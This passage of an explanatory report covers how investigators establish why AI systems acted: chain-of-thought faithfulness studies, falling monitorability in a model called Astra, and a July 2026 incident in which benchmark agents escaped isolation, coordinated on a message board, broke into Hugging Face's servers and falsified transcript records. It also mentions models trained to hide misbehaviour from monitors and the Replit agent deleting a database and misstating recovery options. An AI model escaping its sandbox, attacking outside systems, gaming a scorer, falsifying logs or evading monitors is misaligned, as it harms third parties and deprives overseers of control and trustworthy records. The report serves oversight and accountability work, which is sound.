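So a statement such as "this model's reasoning is 80 percent faithful" means little unless the reader knows which hints and which classifier produced the figure. Even the stricter judge read only the text, to decide whether the reasoning presented the hint as important. The evidence that the hint was in fact important came from the change in the answer.

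### What the answer leaves out

Many models produce a long reasoning text and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted option.

| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
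| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap varied widely between models. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 20 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, although 93 percent of its reasoning texts did.

These percentages are rough because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which may appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so many may simply have been brief, although the paper's title suggests concealment.

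The size of the gap matters more to an investigator than its cause. A shop that keeps only the final message to the customer will often lose the one part of the model's output that mentioned the delivery code.

### Leaving something out is not always unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiments treat incomplete accounts as false ones. A network computes many things at once, and a readable text has to leave most of them out. In some settings, letting models write more raised the share of cases that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

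Researchers have found that a hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer through its reasoning without being mentioned there. For example, a hint in favour of C might lead the model to make an arithmetic mistake that produces C. One way to test this is to copy the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. If the model still answers C, the text was enough to produce the answer. The reasoning would then be a real cause of the answer but a poor explanation of it, since a reader would see the mistake but not learn why the model made it.

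Barez and colleagues reply that even a modest amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous if people rely on the text. Both sides can be right, because Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. But someone investigating a single refund can't tell from the text alone whether something important is missing.

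A stronger argument for written reasoning is that models sometimes need it to do the task. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing any reasoning, because it only has to copy a letter. But if a task takes more steps than the network can carry out internally, the model has to do some of the work in the text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a reader when they need the text to do the task. The hint experiments may therefore make written reasoning look less informative than it is on long, difficult tasks. They seem a fair guide to the refund decision, which a capable model could probably make in one step.

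This argument concerns *monitorability*, the degree to which someone reading the text can detect a given behaviour. Monitorability doesn't require faithfulness. An agent's reasoning might leave out most of what led it to cheat on a programming test but still contain the words "make the test pass without fixing the bug". Those words are enough to detect the cheating, but they may not explain why the agent cheated this time after doing honest work on the previous ten tests.

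Training can destroy this advantage. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models during training when a monitor found plans to misbehave in their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave. An investigator should ask the provider whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning. If it did, the absence of suspicious text is weaker evidence that the model did not misbehave.

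### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its new Astra model reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. For most output lengths, even a monitor given the model's full context did significantly worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

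*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning and has much more control over what it writes when it knows somebody is monitoring it. News reports attributed the first change to a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, like the research models with hidden reasoning steps, but OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this.

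OpenAI says the evidence for evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. These are OpenAI's own evaluations, though the company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its flagship product.

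As models become able to do more tasks without writing anything down, the argument that a model needed its written reasoning to reach an answer applies to fewer answers. A newer model may need no written reasoning for a decision that took an older model a page, and any text it writes may have little to do with the decision. For explaining a refund, this is probably a bigger worry than deliberate evasion.

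The trend varies across companies. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but found its reasoning still readable and informative. Each company uses its own tests, so nobody can rank the models by how easy they are to monitor.

### What the company using the model receives

So far, the investigator has had the reasoning text. In practice, a provider may give the shop all of it, a summary or nothing.

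Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding a model's full reasoning. Competitors could use the text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving the full text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. Several developers have set some precedent by giving METR access to the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms, but such arrangements don't help an ordinary shop with a disputed refund.

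A summary of the model's reasoning is better than nothing, but it supports fewer conclusions than the full text. If the summary doesn't mention the delivery code, staff can't tell whether the model left it out or the summary did. A tidy summary would also remove useful inconsistencies, such as a third side that is 16 cm in one line and 13 cm in the next. Staff also can't edit one step and let the model continue from there, because they don't have the original text.

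The trace should therefore label the reasoning field as full, summarized or withheld. An empty field with no label could mean that the model wrote no reasoning or that the provider withheld it. The shop should also store the provider's request identifier so the provider can find the original reasoning if it still has it.

A model's full reasoning isn't always readable. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that put "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow. An investigator should keep both, because an interpretation reflects someone's view of what the agent meant, and another reader may disagree.

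### Asking the model afterwards

If the trace contains no reasoning, staff may ask the model why it refused, but the new call has no access to the computation behind the refusal.

To test whether models can *introspect*, or report on their own processing, researchers need independent evidence of what happened inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a case with such evidence, from Anthropic's work with attribution graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, with features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out a large part of what the model had done.

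In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that the reasoning of 11 models mentioned the hint they had been given in 21 percent of 1,908 trials in the ordinary condition. When Mehta asked in a follow-up message whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, the models said they had noticed a hint in 99 percent of trials. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them.

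The experiment doesn't establish that a model noticed the hint when it first answered, because the question and hint were still in the conversation at the follow-up and the model could have found the hint then. The follow-up is also a leading question. In a separate test, Mehta told models to look for hints before answering 220 questions that contained none, and they reported one in 68 percent of cases. Nobody tried the follow-up question on prompts without hints, so it is unknown how often models would have said they had noticed a hint that wasn't there.

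Mehta's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. The rates for the follow-up allow for about 33 denials in the main experiment. But another table lists 382 cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and in these the model later denied it 317 times and admitted it 65 times. Perhaps in most of the 317 cases the model admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had any influence. If so, the models were least reliable about the hint's influence, which is what an investigator cares about.

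The Replit agent made a different kind of mistake when it told the user that a rollback wouldn't restore the deleted database. That claim was about the software the agent was running on, not its own reasoning, and the agent could have known the answer only from documentation, from a tool or by trying the rollback. A user who believed the claim might have given up on recoverable data.

When a model later makes a statement about its answer, it helps to ask what information that statement would have to be based on. If nothing in the conversation bears on the statement, it is a guess, however confident it sounds.

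A later explanation can still suggest what to test. If the explanation attributes the answer to the delivery code, staff can remove the code from the recorded prompt and replay the call. The replay provides the evidence, and its value doesn't depend on who or what suggested the test.

### What each kind of statement supports

In work on models that explain human choices, Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. Wang argues that a model should get credit only for the strongest of these that the evidence supports. The same rule works for what a model writes about its own decisions.

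| Statement | What an investigator may infer | What she should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer mentions the delivery code | The code was in the text from which the model computed its answer, and may have caused the refusal | Change the code in the prompt, and separately edit the remark in the reasoning |
| Reasoning before the answer doesn't mention the code | Very little, especially if the decision was easy | Test the code anyway if there is another reason to suspect it |
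| Reasoning contains a plan to break a rule | A strong lead, even if the rest is incomplete | Look for matching actions in the trace |
| The message to the customer gives a reason | What the customer was told | Compare it with the reasoning and the policy |
| The provider's summary gives a reason | The reasoning probably contained something similar | Ask the provider for the original |
| The model explains its motive afterwards | A hypothesis | Replay the original call with the supposed cause changed |
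| The model makes a claim about files, tools or backups afterwards | Nothing until somebody checks | Check directly |

The best evidence comes from combining these tests. Suppose the reasoning mentions the delivery code, and refusals become rare both when staff remove the code from the prompt and when they edit only the remark about it in the reasoning. The staff can then say with some confidence that the model usually refuses this order because it treats the code as a promotion, and that the code leads to refusal through the step the model wrote down. They still don't know why the model reads "promotional" that way, but they know enough to rewrite the policy.

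## What could investigators establish about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to reach each other and the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without OpenAI intending it, they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

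Three groups investigated the incident. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

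| Investigators | Main records | Period covered | Agents' reasoning text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded events from the attack | The intrusion | No |
| OpenAI | Logs of its own systems, files the agents left behind, records of test and training runs | 20 April to 20 July | Yes |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' main message board, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July on | Yes |

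### Identifying the attacker

Hugging Face used only the log of the attacker's actions to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It analyzed the log with language models, so this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

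Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it couldn't tell which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or an open one.

The answer came from comparing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, which were ambiguous on their own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account.

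OpenAI could then date many of the events to the minute. Its report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 of its transcript and 11:00 at entry 300, they would date entry 250 to 10:30. This method is inaccurate when one action takes much longer than the others. They checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. For some technical details of the break-in, they relied on the two companies' timelines.

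### How the agents worked together

Hugging Face saw signs of a swarm, but its logs didn't cover OpenAI's systems, where the agents had organised themselves on an improvised message board. Even Hugging Face's later technical timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent" in the singular.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

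The messages also showed agents assigning each other tasks, reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. A single transcript would show an agent taking instructions from an unfamiliar agent, but not where those instructions originated. This is a practical reason to combine the logs of several agents, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues had suggested in 2024.

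The investigators almost didn't get most of this evidence. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three authors' transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

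OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time, they traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93, identified a likely or certain author for six more and failed on one. They concluded that their agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. That seems a little confident, since one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 percent. The transcripts were also incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

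### Why did they attack Hugging Face?

Hugging Face had to infer the agent's motive from its actions. After learning about the evaluation, the company described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had inferred Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

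The reasoning text contradicts that last suggestion. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended, and found none that believed the attack was part of the task. Some agents questioned whether the attack was ethical, and at least one refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did.

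The text also revealed a less obvious motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out another way to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. So they hoped to use data held by Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Much of the attack therefore seems to have been driven by a false belief that the agents took from a research paper about the benchmark. Investigators could find that belief in the transcripts but not in Hugging Face's log of actions, and only someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could tell that it was false.

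To find out how common this motive was, the investigators picked 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and label every reason each agent gave for joining.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
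| Obtaining infrastructure or credentials for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 percent. OpenAI emphasizes solutions instead. It reports that the agents wanted to cheat by finding them, but gives no comparable count.

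The two accounts overlap, because an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer. The account that emphasizes the scorer seems better supported, since it explains why agents that already had an answer kept going. But Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say they had no time to inspect these labels in detail.

Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, so it matters whether the agents behaved as their stated motives would predict, and some did. The agent that had sent so many assignments asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face and its test, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which makes their talk of helping peers harder to dismiss.

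OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks played a role. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their number, they came up more than 40 times as often as the other tasks. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Task difficulty and reasoning time may both have contributed, and these figures don't separate their effects.

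Investigators could test this directly by replaying some of the runs with one added sentence saying that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then left Hugging Face alone, that would confirm the false belief as a cause. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because they had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. In a related experiment, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that agents compromised systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the system prompt and scaffold of its coding product. This shows that the setup matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the belief about the scorer mattered.

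### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Both the transcripts and the analyses were hard to follow, which made the agents' work difficult to check by hand.

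Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other mistakes remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case thought the first analysis might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

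Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them. They also worried that reading about agents cooperating to break the rules might make Sol more inclined to do the same.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages came from searching for text patterns, so it hardly depends on Sol's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers came from Sol's classifications, but whether an agent took part in an attack is fairly concrete. The weaknesses most affect the finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans, as opposed to automated checks, because a lenient analyst would report few such cases even if there were many. An unrelated model, such as the one Hugging Face used, wouldn't have had Sol's connection to the incident, though it might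 have made just as many ordinary mistakes.

### Records that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified records in about 7 percent of them. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but their searches missed some known cases, and a more careful falsification would be harder to find. In the reasoning they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

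OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

An investigator therefore can't treat a transcript as proof of what an agent did, even if the agent's developer hands it over unedited and a hash chain shows nobody has changed it since. Important entries need support from a record the agent couldn't control. For example, the transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, and Hugging Face separately reports cutting them off that day.

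Investigators should be similarly cautious about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that anyone made important changes to the copy, but they can't rule it out. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence of what happened on its servers, provided the agents couldn't change those too.

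### Would monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this claim in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the incident. Its report doesn't give the monitor's false alarm rate.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about cheating. OpenAI already monitored reasoning text in July, but mainly when its staff used models for coding, rather than in research tests like this one.

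Somebody also has to act on an alert. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A second investigation followed an outage in early July. OpenAI shut down and replaced the affected system, then resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

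OpenAI has since changed the procedure as well as the monitor. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have made more difference in June than better detection. The monitor depends on models writing down their plans, so it may work less well on Astra.

### Who controlled the investigation?

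Under the terms of the independent investigation, OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, which paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used, which is directly relevant to why the model behaved as it did.

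Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the work but accepted computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators' report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because the investigators could have used the same statement to tell readers about a serious disagreement. But it doesn't cover any records that OpenAI never showed them.

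The arrangement still produced evidence that the public wouldn't otherwise have. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI first chose to leave the gaps, saying the data would take much longer to assemble. After the investigators' second draft explained how much might be missing, OpenAI supplied most of what they had asked for. The investigators consider this an excellent precedent.

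METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble ones in the proposal, including what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three topics from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what could correct it.

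OpenAI examined the training itself. In one run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded this. It also believes the message board grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which had taught agents that working together helps. If so, some of the causes predate every transcript that Wijk and colleagues read. To check this independently, they would have needed the training records and preferably a working copy of the model.

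## What must be recorded by law, for how long, and who may see it?

OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, and it set the terms. But some laws oblige companies to keep records or explain decisions. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, mainly for systems it classes as "high-risk", which include systems that assess people for loans but not refund assistants.

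Suppose a lender uses a system built much like the shop's. It fetches an applicant's bank transactions, and a single model call uses them to classify her income as "stable" or "unstable". Ordinary code then refuses anyone whose income is classified as unstable. The system refuses one applicant, and a full trace shows that the model call was decisive, but nobody knows why the model answered "unstable".

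The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Here, a software vendor is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and a third company runs the language model.

### What a high-risk system must log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents, model versions or tool results, so it leaves open how much intermediate state a log must contain.

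The law sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This leaves out most intermediate state, including the other candidates and the similarity score that such a system typically gives each stored face. A log that met only the minimum therefore couldn't show whether a wrongly identified man was a clear match or barely ahead of someone else.

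A full trace would probably satisfy Article 12 easily. The opaque model call doesn't prevent this, because the article requires a record of events but not of the reasons behind them.

Some readers of Article 12 want fuller records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and keeping the versions of its training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a good argument about what investigators need but a weaker reading of the law, since Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

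Technical standards may eventually settle some of the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project listing of the German standards body DIN, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

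The standard sets out common requirements and an information model for logs. Companies are meant to use it with a risk management system, so a company's own view of its risks will presumably still affect what it records.

### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties, partly because the standards were late.

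| Duty | Who has it | Formal date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

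The December date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing someone's credit. The August 2028 date applies to AI in certain regulated products.

The last two duties appear to be in force already, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the August 2026 date. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A transitional rule exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before that part applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every such system in use today, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to comply with Articles 73 and 86 yet.

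The Omnibus explains that if a provider sells one unit before the deadline, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same, so the lender could buy an exempt system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that replaced the language model might well lose the exemption, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change of design.

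The logging rule doesn't cover some products. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle laws, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same category. When the Commission adopts AI requirements under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements into account, so a self-driving car like the one in Tempe may eventually be subject to a similar logging duty under vehicle law.

### Six months of logs

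Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

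Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. If the lender refuses the applicant on 10 January and she first hears in August that others had the same experience, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period may have deleted hers in July. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for some systems, five years to impose penalties for an infringement. The Act also requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the third year might therefore have documents showing how the designers meant the system to work, but no record of what it did in this applicant's case.

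The duty to keep logs covers only what the system logged, so vendors have a mild incentive to record less.

The duty to keep logs also applies only to those under the company's control. If the language model's operator withholds the reasoning text, the vendor and the lender can't keep it. The vendor has some leverage, because Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement with component suppliers covering the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this requirement subject to fines. A vendor could use the agreement to ask for exact model versions and for notice before the operator deletes anything.

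A model operator may keep records for much less than six months. In 2025, for example, the published terms for OpenAI's programming interface let OpenAI keep customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, with exceptions for legal requirements. Approved customers could arrange for them not to be kept at all, which is called zero data retention. A lender that relied on OpenAI's 30-day copy would lose it about five months before the Act's minimum period ended, so it needs to store the prompt and reply itself.

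### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly causes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the lender's system could qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or the deployer where relevant, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, which seems sensible, since OpenAI took 37 days to publish its technical report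 after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

A trace helps the provider establish the link quickly, but handing one over wouldn't meet the duty. The provider also has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. An opaque model call needn't prevent any of this, because the link that matters is between the *system* and the harm, and the vendor can correct the problem by replacing the model without learning why it answered "unstable".

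Under the article, the provider also must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. If the shop's staff deleted the 14-day policy to see whether the refusals stopped, they might well fix the fault, but nobody could repeat the original search. Anyone who has to make an urgent repair should therefore copy the affected configuration and data first.

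The Act set a deadline of August 2025 for guidance on this duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September and describes the reports as both an early warning system for harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. Reports can give early warning even when their causes are only roughly known. For example, if 40 lenders report unexplained refusals after the same model update, an authority can act before anyone has explained any of the refusals.

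### Root causes and general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to notify the AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signatories undertake to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Signatories also undertake to keep this documentation for at least five years.

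A full trace contains much of this material. Of the EU texts discussed here, only this one clearly requires something like a causal explanation, but it doesn't require the computation inside the model. A provider could probably meet the requirement for an opaque call by reporting counterfactual tests on the recorded prompt. Because the provider has the weights, it could also examine the activations.

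The analysis is harder when a customer has zero data retention. The provider may have the weights but no copy of the prompt that led to the harm, while the customer has the prompt but no weights. Neither can carry out the analysis without the other's cooperation.

### What the rejected applicant may learn

The AI Act doesn't entitle the applicant to the logs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that used the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

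The explanation must describe the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A full trace would hardly be clear or meaningful to the applicant, so the lender would have to use it to write something shorter, such as "We refused your application because our system classed your income as unstable. It based this on twelve months of transactions from your current account, and no member of staff reviewed it." This explains the system's role even though the model call is opaque.

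It is less clear whether the sample letter covers the main elements of the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The letter would let her check the account and the period, but she couldn't challenge the finding that her income was "unstable" without knowing what had made it look that way.

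Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the article's practical effect may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides an equivalent. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are made without human involvement. Article 86 matters more when a staff member makes the final decision using the system's output.

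The most important ruling on the GDPR right is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information nor sufficiently explaining why it could not. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company must do.

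She can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, much as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed.

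A full trace would therefore fail as an explanation, but it is valuable as evidence because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied". The lender's general description of its system is not enough if the run used an old prompt or someone else's transactions.

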